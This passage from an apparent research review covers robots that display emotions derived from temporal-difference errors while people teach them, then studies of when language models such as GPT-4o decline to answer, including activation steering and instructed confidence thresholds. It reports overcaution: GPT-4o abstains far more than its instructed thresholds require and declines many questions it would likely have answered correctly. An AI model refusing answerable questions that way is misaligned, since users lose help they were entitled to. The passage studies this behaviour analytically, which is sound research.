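Broekens and Chetouani made their proposal in a position paper that lists unsolved problems. A long run of negative errors might look more natural expressed as frustration than as distress. Designers must also decide how strongly and for how long a robot should express a momentary error. People who see a robot express fear will probably expect it to avoid the cause, but a robot can express fear without changing its behaviour.

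### An iCub that learns a sequence of balls

Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tested these ideas on iCub, a humanoid robot with a movable face. The robot stood at a table with five balls in a row and had to learn a sequence of balls that the experimenter had chosen. Its teacher sat opposite and could use a joystick to give continuous feedback from −100 to +100 while the robot acted.

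Each of the 23 participants taught the robot in two sessions. In the mechanical session, it only pointed at the balls it chose. In the expressive session, it also used three signals, which the system selected mainly according to the TD error:

- **Face.** The robot showed a positive, negative or neutral expression to indicate how satisfied it was with the result of its action.
- **Movement.** When it was certain, it pointed directly. When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand about in mid-air, as if thinking.
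- **Gaze.** It looked at the chosen ball before pointing to it, after any hesitation.

People gave feedback earlier when the robot was expressive. In the mechanical sessions, they started on average halfway through the pointing movement and gave most of their feedback at the end. In the expressive sessions, they started when the robot looked at a ball, so they were already giving clear feedback when it began to point. The robot's gaze can explain this without emotion or learning, because it shows which ball the robot will point to, and a robot that had learned nothing could also look at its target before pointing.

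While the robot hesitated, people on average gave negative feedback, which was very slight before it chose the right ball and stronger before it chose a wrong one. Matarese and Sciutti suggest that people had noticed that the robot needed help and wanted to communicate something to it. The feedback may also have differed because the robot's moving hand partly revealed its choice early, so that some people were already judging the ball. That would not explain the negative feedback before right choices.

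What this early feedback meant matters because the robot learned from the joystick. In the 2021 journal version, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Matarese, Sciutti and Rea used the human feedback as the reward and found a reliable time window for recording it. The 2020 paper does not specify when the robot read the joystick, so it is unclear whether the disapproval during hesitation entered the reward.

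If the robot counted feedback given while it hesitated, its hesitation could have caused more hesitation. Suppose the robot expects feedback of 60 and averages the joystick position over its whole movement. The teacher gives −20 during the first third, while the robot hesitates, and +80 once she sees that it has chosen the right ball. The average is about 47, so the robot gets a TD error of −13 for a correct choice. If it had pointed directly and received +80 throughout, the error would have been +20. If negative errors make the robot hesitate, it will hesitate again at the next correct choice. Recording feedback only after the robot has looked at a ball would prevent this.

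In questionnaires, people rated the expressive robot higher on five measures:

| Rating | t(22), in favour of the expressive robot | p |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy (how alive it seems) | 5.86 | < 0.0001 |
| Human likeness | 4.57 | 0.0001 |
| Ability to feel joy | 4.54 | 0.0001 |
| Ability to feel pleasure | 3.49 | 0.0020 |
| Likeability | 2.22 | 0.0367 |

None of these ratings measures whether people knew what the robot had learned. A robot that smiles probably seems more alive whatever makes it smile. Matarese and Sciutti conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher, but their results support the narrower claim that gaze helps people anticipate the robot's choice.

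The journal version reports that teachers understood the robot's learning better when the robot was expressive. It also reports that movements revealed more than facial expressions, and that gaze worked well for showing the next choice. But uncertain movements sometimes led people to misinterpret the action. This may be because a hand that wavers above a row of balls can seem to point at several of them. Matarese and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance showing the robot's doubt against making its goal easy to see.

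### What the face reveals about the next choice

*Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, reports that people took the robot's facial expression for a reaction to their feedback, although it also reflected the robot's learning. They were partly right, because their feedback was the reward. At the end of a sequence, when no more rewards follow, the TD error is the feedback received minus the feedback expected. If the robot expects +80 and the teacher gives +60, the error is −20 and the robot looks unhappy even though it was praised. If it expects −80 and gets −50, the error is +30 and it looks pleased even though it was scolded.

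The following invented cases show why such a face is a poor guide to confidence. Each concerns the last ball in a sequence.

| Case | Expected feedback | Actual feedback | TD error | Face | Evidence that the ball is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky first guess | 0 | +80 | +80 | strong joy | one success |
| Tenth correct choice | +80 | +80 | 0 | neutral | strong |
| Correct again, but the teacher is less generous | +80 | +60 | −20 | distress | strong |
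| Known wrong ball, tried again | −80 | −80 | 0 | neutral | none |

The robot looks happiest after a single success, and it shows the same neutral face for a ball it knows is right as for one it knows is wrong. A teacher who reads joy as confidence would stop teaching too early after that first success, and a teacher who reads distress as doubt could teach more than necessary.

A smile or a frown mainly shows whether the robot's recent prediction errors were positive or negative. The size of those errors would be a better guide to what the robot has learned, despite the effects of chance.

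### A NAO that learns three colours

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked 61 adults to teach the colours red, green and blue to NAO, a humanoid robot. The robot asked which colour its eyes should be, the person named one, and the robot lit its eyes and asked whether the colour was right. It learned using SARSA, a temporal-difference (TD) method that updates the value of each action using the value of the next action the agent takes.

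Each person met only one version of the robot. For 20 people, it showed no emotion and made neutral remarks such as "Okay". For another 20, it expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases such as "Hooray". For the other 21, it also named the colour it was hopeful or fearful about.

The robot expressed joy when the TD error after an action was above 0.2, and distress when it was below −0.2. Before it asked for another colour, it considered the three requests the person might make and calculated the TD error it would expect from its own response to each, using only transitions it had already observed. It then picked the largest error in absolute size, and showed hope if this error was above 0.2 or fear if it was below −0.2. Lycklama à Nijeholt raised the threshold from 0 to 0.2 so that people would see the emotions disappear within a 15-minute session, as she explains in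 the master's thesis behind the paper, *Is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning enhanced if the robot emotes its learning progress?* (2023).

The thesis gives a step size of 0.5. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the display for a single colour develops as follows:

| Correct answers so far | Value of the right response | Latest TD error | Joy | Anticipated TD error | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
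| 0 | 0 | none | no | none | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.25 | yes | 0.125 | no |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.125 | no | 0.06 | no |

The robot expresses hope about a colour it has got right once or twice, and stops as it masters the colour. A teacher who understands the theory can read the disappearance of hope as progress, but one who mistakes hope for confidence would think the robot was becoming less sure.

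### Almost no difference between the versions

The robot's version had no significant effect on human likeness, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence when tested together (F(8, 108) = 1.325, p = 0.239), or on novelty, stimulation, efficiency and attractiveness when tested together (F(8, 108) = 1.647, p = 0.120). Among the separate ratings, only novelty differed significantly, rising from 3.24 out of 5 without emotions to 3.69 with them (p = 0.034 after correction for multiple comparisons). Animacy rose from 2.89 to 3.27, but the overall difference between the three versions was not quite significant (p = 0.052).

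The emotions had no significant effect on the number of rounds the robot needed, the colours people chose or how often they repeated a colour it already knew while it still had others to learn. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that emotions based on TD errors neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. However, with about 20 people per version, a comparison between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations, so the results can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

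The teachers also had little influence on the robot's learning. Lycklama à Nijeholt notes that they controlled only the order of the colours. To avoid speech recognition errors, the program calculated the reward itself instead of using their answers about whether a colour was right. A teacher who understood the robot perfectly could have saved a few rounds by requesting the colours it hadn't learned, but could not have given it better feedback.

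In the debriefing, everyone who had met an emotional robot could identify all the emotions it had expressed. But two people gave different explanations for its fear, even though this version of the robot named the colour. One thought the robot feared colours it was struggling to learn. The other thought it feared colours with negative associations, because it had happened to show fear only of red.

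Looking back, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens judged the task unsuitable and proposed three criteria for a fair test:

- **Complexity.** The task should be too complex for the teacher to follow easily. With three colours, people could remember for themselves what the robot had got right.
- **Useful information.** The emotion should show the teacher how to influence the robot's actions. A robot that fears red still has to learn red, so its fear gives her no reason to teach differently.
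- **Autonomy.** The robot should make some decisions alone, so that its emotions can prompt the teacher to step in. Researchers could then count how often she intervenes constructively.

In one suggested example of autonomy, a teacher who sees the robot's fear could steer it away from danger. This would not work for harm the robot has fully learned to expect, so a designer who wants a danger warning should probably base it on predicted harm rather than prediction error.

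### Why the iCub and NAO results differ

The two experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Expressive behaviour had its strongest effect on animacy in the iCub experiment, and animacy also rose with NAO, though not quite significantly. In both cases, the clearest benefit was that the robot seemed livelier or more novel.

The iCub participants saw both versions of the robot. Comparing each person's two ratings removes differences between generous and strict raters, so it can reveal smaller effects. But people who see both a plain robot and an expressive one can guess what the experimenters are interested in. The NAO participants saw only one version, so their ratings are less likely to be influenced by such guesses but vary more.

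Matarese and Sciutti measured the timing of feedback and people's impressions, while Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens also measured the robot's learning and its teachers' choices. The iCub robot looked at its chosen ball before pointing, and people could react to its gaze immediately. NAO expressed hope and fear before the person had named a colour, so these expressions could not reveal which colour the robot would display.

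The NAO task may have been too simple to reveal a benefit, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Matarese and Sciutti also chose a very simple task. Researchers could test the teacher's understanding more directly by pausing either robot and asking the teacher which answers the robot already knows and what it will do next.

### Hope and fear redefined as certainty

Angelopoulos and colleagues, at the University of Naples, responded to the misread iCub displays by separating the robot's reactions to feedback from its certainty. Their robot shows joy or sadness in direct response to the teacher's feedback, whatever it has learned. Hope and fear now show how certain the robot is about its current action, instead of the gains or losses it anticipates. It points strongly and fast to show hope, and indecisively to show fear.

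The robot chooses between hope and fear according to how much its value for the action has just changed, in relation to the old value:

D = |(Q′ − Q) / Q|

Here Q is the old value and Q′ the new one. If D is at most 0.1, the robot shows hope, and otherwise it shows fear. The relative change in the TD error determines the intensity:

ΔTD = |(TD′ − TD) / TD|

| ΔTD | If D is at most 0.1 | If D is above 0.1 |
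|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | strong hope | weak fear |
| From 0.25 to below 0.5 | medium hope | medium fear |
| 0.5 or more | weak hope | strong fear |

For example, if a value rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and the error falls from 1.0 to 0.9, D is 0.05 and ΔTD is 0.1, so the robot shows strong hope. This signal is closer to certainty than the sign of a TD error is, because it depends on whether the value has settled.

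Under these formulas, the intensity of the robot's hope reflects the step size, a setting chosen by the programmer. When an action always earns the same feedback and nothing follows it, every update shrinks the TD error by a fraction equal to the step size, so ΔTD always equals the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the robot shows strong hope once D is small enough. With a step size of 0.5, it never gets beyond weak hope, even after many identical results. Neither formula works if the old quantity is exactly 0, so the robot also needs a special rule for its first attempts.

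A settled value may also be low. If a ball always earns −3, its value settles near −3 and D becomes small. If the robot tries that ball again, it will point to it quickly and confidently, even though past rewards indicate that the ball is wrong. The display would correctly show that the robot can predict the reward, but an observer would probably conclude that the robot thinks the choice is right.

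Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this model on two groups, 28 people in total. The robot had to guess a secret code of two balls, each in one of three colours, and the person rated each guess from −3 to 3. One group saw only the robot's reactions to feedback, while the other also saw hope and fear. About three quarters of those who saw hope and fear believed the robot had learned from their feedback, compared with half of the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The group that saw hope and fear also felt the robot met their expectations slightly better, rating it 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 (p = 0.07).

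People who saw the robot express hope and fear rated its guesses higher, averaging 0.93 compared with 0.09. Angelopoulos and colleagues take this to confirm that people empathised more with the robot, although the difference falls short of the usual significance level (p = 0.07). The robot may also have guessed better in that group. If sympathy did raise the ratings, it could harm learning, because a rating given out of kindness contains less information about the code. The display would then have changed the feedback for reasons unrelated to the task, as happened with the trainers who pressed keys to shrink an uncertainty bar.

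### A robot that comments on its own errors

Words can be more specific than a face or a gesture. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues had a robot comment on its TD errors in what they call inner speech. The robot, a Furhat with a projected face, learned to move two cubes between three pillars to match an arrangement chosen by the participant. The 108 participants watched by video call, gave no feedback, and were asked to press a stop button when they believed the robot had learned the best route.

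One group heard remarks, another saw facial expressions, and the third got a mixture, mostly with expressions for small errors and remarks for larger ones. The spoken remarks included these:

| TD error | Remark |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.000000001 | "I am learning in baby steps" |
| Above 0.000000001, up to 0.00001 | "I am getting better" |
| Above 0.00001, up to 0.1 | "I am learning" |
| Above 0.1, up to 1 | "I am doing great" |
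| −0.001 to just below −0.0009 | "This is not good" |
| −1 to just below −0.001 | "It was not a good move at all" |

These remarks describe the robot's latest prediction error, though they sound like reports on its progress. The robot got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.001 for each move. If its values started at 0, its first accidental success would have produced an error of about 1, and the robot would have said "I am doing great". Once it had learned the route, the same success would have produced an error near 0, and it would have said "I am learning in baby steps". At the start, it would have said "This is not good" after even the best possible move, unless that move reached the goal immediately, because the error would have been −0.001.

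In the facial version, the robot showed confidence in response to the smallest positive errors, from 0 to 0.000000001. This is a reasonable choice for a robot that has learned the task, but another robot described itself as a slow beginner in response to the same errors.

Despite these problems, participants who heard remarks pressed the stop button significantly earlier than those who saw facial expressions (p = 0.046). Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that inner speech made the robot's learning more transparent. But an early stop shows better understanding only if the robot has finished learning by then. A more direct measure, the gap between the robot learning the route and the person pressing the button, did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in stopping times would also not be significant under a standard correction for comparing three groups in pairs, which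 requires a p-value below about 0.017.

People found the robot that combined remarks and expressions warmer than the one that only spoke (p = 0.027), and the one with only facial expressions more awkward than the one that spoke (p = 0.037). Ratings of safety, comfort and reliability did not differ significantly. All three groups could also see the robot's latest move and the target arrangement on a screen, so they may have judged its progress mainly from the moves. No group watched the robot learn without remarks or expressions, so the experiment can't show how much either added.

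## Language models that decline to answer when confidence is low

When a language model picks an answer to a question, it gives that answer a probability before anyone checks it, so the probability could help decide whether to answer at all. A robot can comment on its prediction error only after it has acted. In the systems that ask for help, designers wrote the rule that links the signal to the request, but nobody writes such a rule for a model that simply replies "I don't know". The model may be responding to its own low confidence, the topic, or a cautious tone in its instructions.

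In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use their confidence to decide when to abstain, or have this confidence without using it. In four phases, they measured a model's confidence, gave it the option to abstain, altered its internal activity, and told it what confidence threshold to use.

### A probability in place of a value

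Kumaran and colleagues took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and made them multiple choice. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options range from a plausible researcher to "Golden Gate". The model replies with a number from 1 to 4. Just before replying, it computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Its confidence is the probability of the option it chooses.

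This signal is already on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can be compared directly with how often the answers are right. Unlike a value estimate, it does not predict reward, and the experiment has no rewards. But the raw probability only describes which number the model is about to write, and it is usually too high. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used the rescaling method of Guo and colleagues, which divides all the scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using 1,000 separate questions.

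For GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the constant was 4.1. If the four options have scores of 8, 4, 2 and 0, dividing the scores by 4.1 lowers the first option's probability from about 98% to about 57%. The order of the options stays the same, so rescaling does not change which answer the model picks.

### With and without a way out

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options and got 63.7% of 1,000 new questions right. When Kumaran and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence, the error rate fell steadily as confidence rose (r = −0.97). That correlation is between groups, so it is little guide to single answers. For those, AUROC is more relevant because it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90, but the supplement gives 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions, so the supplement's figure is safer to use.

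The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the instructions warned that some might not and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so 69.1% of the answers it gave were right.

This is a small improvement for a large number of refusals. Declining to answer reduced GPT-4o's right answers by 33.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22.9 points. If its preferred answers stayed roughly the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. A strict cut-off on its own confidence would probably have done better. Given an AUROC of 0.746, and assuming the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 82% of answers would be right under a cut-off that let through the same number.

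### A threshold that nobody set

To describe how abstention depended on confidence, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices. Leaving out a small adjustment for question difficulty, it has this form:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the confidence measured in the first phase, before the model could abstain. T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. The curve gives a 73% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.57 and still 27% at 0.97. This transition is much more gradual than under the threshold rules that designers give to robots.

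Whether 77% is a sensible threshold depends on the penalty for mistakes. It would make sense if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 times the reward for a right one, close to the penalty of 3 that gave the can robot its threshold of 0.75. Nobody gave GPT-4o such a penalty, but Kumaran and colleagues suggest that differences between models reflect penalties implicit in their training. They did not test this.

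The 77% figure is also uncertain. It comes from a fit that includes question difficulty, while the published coefficients for confidence alone give a halfway point of 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. Including difficulty barely improved the fit, so it should not have moved the halfway point by 21 percentage points, and one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

A model's implicit threshold also depends on its instructions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used a similar task in which GPT-4o decides whether to release an answer it has already given. GPT-4o abstained on 72.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the instructions urged caution, and on 34.6% when Kumaran removed the warning.

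Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with other possible causes of abstention:

- **Difficulty.** The share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, with the options in a different order each time.
- **Available knowledge.** How closely the question matched the text of Wikipedia articles found by a search.
- **Content of the question.** Ten numbers that summarise its meaning and structure.

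Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these when all of them were in the same statistical model. But the other predictors were crude measures. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, and the ten numbers representing each question's meaning kept only 23% of the variation in the original description. Confidence explained a modest part of GPT-4o's behaviour, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate.

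Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models. The third column of figures below is calculated from each model's shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%).

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right among answers given | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
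| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

They also tried a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Excluding it makes sense statistically, since about 40 abstentions are too few to fit the curve well, but it weakens their conclusion that language models in general come to use confidence this way. Llama may contain a good confidence signal and hardly act on it, which is the possibility the experiment was meant to examine.

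### Adding confidence from the inside

The second phase shows a correlation, so something else could cause both low confidence and abstention. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity. This requires access to that activity, so they used Gemma 3 27B, which Google lets anyone download.

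A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. To find a direction that corresponds to confidence, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations from 25 questions that Gemma answered with high confidence and subtracted the average from 25 it answered with low confidence. If there were only two activations, averaging (3, 5) for the high-confidence answers and (1, 6) for the low-confidence ones, the direction would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to a new question's activations of (2, 2) would give (3, 1.5), and subtracting half would give (1, 2.5).

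They ranked the questions by the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the direction could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. They then added or subtracted the direction at one layer at a time while Gemma worked on 500 other questions and could abstain. Each change was at most 6% of the size of the activations.

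Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0% (both averaged over layers 30 to 40). Steering is unlikely to have merely disrupted the model, since the abstention rate rose or fell depending on the direction of steering.

Steering towards confidence also made the answers less reliable. Of the answers Gemma gave, 59.2% were right under the strongest push towards low confidence and 53.7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Gemma also answered many more questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly rose from about 20% to 50%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from about 14% to 43%. About half of the extra answers were right. This fits the idea that steering reduced Gemma's tendency to decline without giving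 it any knowledge, and it means that engineers could not use this method to make a model more reliable by raising its confidence.

### The paths between steering and abstention

Steering could affect whether a model answers by changing its confidence or by changing how much confidence it requires. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to distinguish these two effects. This method estimates how strongly an intervention changes an intermediate quantity, called the mediator, and how strongly the mediator predicts the outcome. The product of these two estimates is the intervention's indirect effect through the mediator.

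One mediator was the net shift in confidence, meaning the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Before steering, Gemma's average probabilities were 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. If steering moved these to 0.45 and 0.12, the net shift would be 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.21. The other mediator was the change in the decision rule. If Gemma abstained 30% of the time at a given confidence before steering and 20% afterwards, the rule would have shifted by −0.10.

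| Path from steering to abstention | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Relative to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the net shift in confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct effect that remains | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the analysis predicts a yes-or-no choice with a curve, and effects on such a curve don't add up exactly. Subtracting 67.1% and 26.2% from 100% therefore doesn't give the share due to everything else. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly through confidence.

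### Steering confidence or steering abstention

The problem with this conclusion is that the direction was derived partly from abstention. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two sets of questions by a margin that includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the confident set and 0.27 in the other. The direction is the difference between the two sets' averages, so it may represent confidence in an answer, reluctance to abstain (option 5), or both. If it mainly represents reluctance to abstain, the experiment shows only that pushing a model away from abstaining makes it abstain less.

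The mediation analysis cannot settle whether a direction works through confidence, because the net shift in confidence measures almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always gives the reply with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every real answer. With starting probabilities of 0.37 for the top answer and 0.25 for abstaining, it will abstain once the net shift falls below −0.12. Anything that makes the model abstain must change these probabilities, so even a direction that only meant "choose option 5", the option to abstain, would appear to work through confidence.

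Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from the setting in which the model could abstain, because steering directions are usually taken from the context in which they are applied, and the model's confidence is part of a decision about abstaining only when it can abstain. To guard against other explanations, they balanced the positions of the chosen answers, used separate questions to build and test the direction, and compared each question with itself before and after steering. When they added question difficulty to the mediation analysis, the effect through confidence was 71.0% of the total, or 70.5% with a measure of difficulty based on Gemma's own answers.

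These controls make it unlikely that difficulty explains the result, but they don't separate confidence from a tendency to abstain. A better test would take the direction from activations recorded before the model had the option to abstain. The second phase is less open to this objection because it measures confidence in a run without that option, but it shows only a correlation.

### Thresholds given in the instructions

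In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the rule for when to answer, without altering the model's activations. They told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if that probability was above T%, and otherwise to write 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with 1,000 questions at each value.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the instructed threshold T rose, and at every threshold it abstained more on questions where its confidence in the first phase had been low. Confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects. Adding confidence to a statistical model that contained only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. A language model that ignored its confidence and treated T as a general request for caution would have shown only the effect of the threshold.

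Using both is still a long way from following the instruction. For each confidence C, the fitted curve gives the instructed threshold at which the model abstains half the time:

T₅₀ = scale × C + shift

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so if it were 80% confident, it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. Its softness would be 0, so the switch would be abrupt.

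| Model | Scale | Shift | Softness | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even though the instructions required only 46% confidence. When it was 50% confident, the curve gives a T₅₀ (the threshold at which it is equally likely to abstain or answer) of −7.6, so it would abstain on more than half of such questions even at a threshold of 0, where it should answer everything.

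The values in the last column are for the hardest questions, which GPT-4o never got right in 20 runs, because they leave out the part of the fitted rule that depends on difficulty. DeepSeek looks almost ideal on these questions, but for a question of average difficulty, its T₅₀ at 80% confidence would be about 96%, so it would answer too readily. Gemma's would be about 62%.

Telling GPT-4o to answer only when it is 90% sure does not ensure that 90% of its answers will be right. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy among the answers it gave by only about 1 percentage point. KnowNo avoids this problem by calculating its threshold from examples with known answers instead of asking the language model to apply one.

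With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt this way almost guarantees that the threshold will have an effect, so Gemma's result is weak evidence that models naturally follow such instructions. This selection does not guarantee an effect of confidence, which was significant but small. Adding confidence as a predictor raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368.

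Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the instructions change the decision rule but leave the underlying confidence largely unchanged. Their main evidence is that confidence from the first phase still predicts abstention in the fourth. But they measured that confidence in a separate run without any threshold, so the instructions could not have affected it. The probabilities of the real answers in the fourth phase did change with the threshold. Some of that change is arithmetic, since all five probabilities add up to 1 and raising the probability of the fifth option, abstaining, leaves less for the others. It remains unclear whether the instructions also change how sure the model is of its answer.

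### Stated confidence predicts abstention as well

All of these analyses use the probability of the chosen answer. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence. In a separate run, the model saw the question and its own earlier answer and picked one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The next table compares the two measures. Its last three columns give the pseudo-R² for predicting abstention in the second phase, using regressions that also include difficulty, available knowledge and the content of the question.

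| Model | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Predicting abstention from probability | From stated confidence | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

The models' stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it predicted abstention about as well as the answer's probability did, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. This result held after Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the stated confidence to match the models' accuracy, so poor calibration does not explain it.

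Kumaran and colleagues think both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. To look for this state, they trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's activations, on Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. The probes could estimate both kinds of confidence. The activations also predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers removed what the two confidence measures could predict. They don't know what this extra information is, but it doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

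### A direction built before abstention comes up

Kumaran's follow-up study comes closer to the test that the steering experiment lacked. It has the same lead author as the earlier work, so it is not an independent replication, but it covers newer models, including Gemma 4 31B. The model answers a question and, in a separate run, states its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Abstention is not mentioned until that last step.

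Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, then computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average for the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from the average for the 100 with the highest. Gemma 4 had no option to abstain at that point, so the direction cannot contain a preference for that option. Kumaran also removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction built from answer probabilities, and used the remainder to steer Gemma 4's later decision about whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence made it abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence made it abstain slightly less, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. The test used 200 questions and only this model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

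This answers part of the objection to the earlier experiment. Something in the activations that correlates with stated confidence, and is present before the prompt mentions abstaining, can influence whether the model abstains. But it may not be an estimate of whether the answer is correct. A probe on the same activations predicted Gemma 4's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted the correctness of its answer with an AUROC of only 0.66.

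Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC was 0.16 higher for abstention, on average, across eight models, four sets of questions and several prompts. For answer probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly shows how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

Part of that difference could arise automatically. If a model abstains whenever it would state a confidence below 60%, its stated confidence will predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), which Kumaran takes as evidence of a separate readiness to commit to an answer.

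A flawed estimate of correctness could produce the same result. A model that overestimates its accuracy on sports questions will state too much confidence in its answers to them and withhold too few. If the part of its confidence that tracks correctness is removed, the remaining overconfidence still predicts whether the model abstains, but not whether it is right. For a user, which explanation is right hardly matters, because in both cases a confident statement is better evidence that the model will give an answer than that the answer is true.

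Four of the models in the follow-up, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, write out their reasoning before they answer. On all four question sets, each of them abstained more often on questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. But answer probabilities, the main signal in the original experiment, are harder to use with these models, because by the end of its reasoning a model has usually settled on one answer and gives it nearly all of the probability. Kumaran had to measure the probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it. In four of the seven cases with suitable data, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than these probabilities did.

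How much of this behaviour comes from training is also an open question, and it bears on Llama's 4%. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that models already have a weak ability to evaluate their own answers, and that later training connects this ability to their stated confidence and their decisions to delegate. It tests this idea on a smaller Llama model, partly by intervening on the model's internal directions. If the idea is right, a model that almost never abstains may need training to use its existing confidence signal more than it needs a better one.

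## Whether a language model's stated confidence matches its internal estimate

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. A year later, Tian and colleagues found that chat models trained on human feedback stated confidence levels that were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers (cited in Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*). These findings gave many people reason to think that asking a model was the best way to find out how sure it was.

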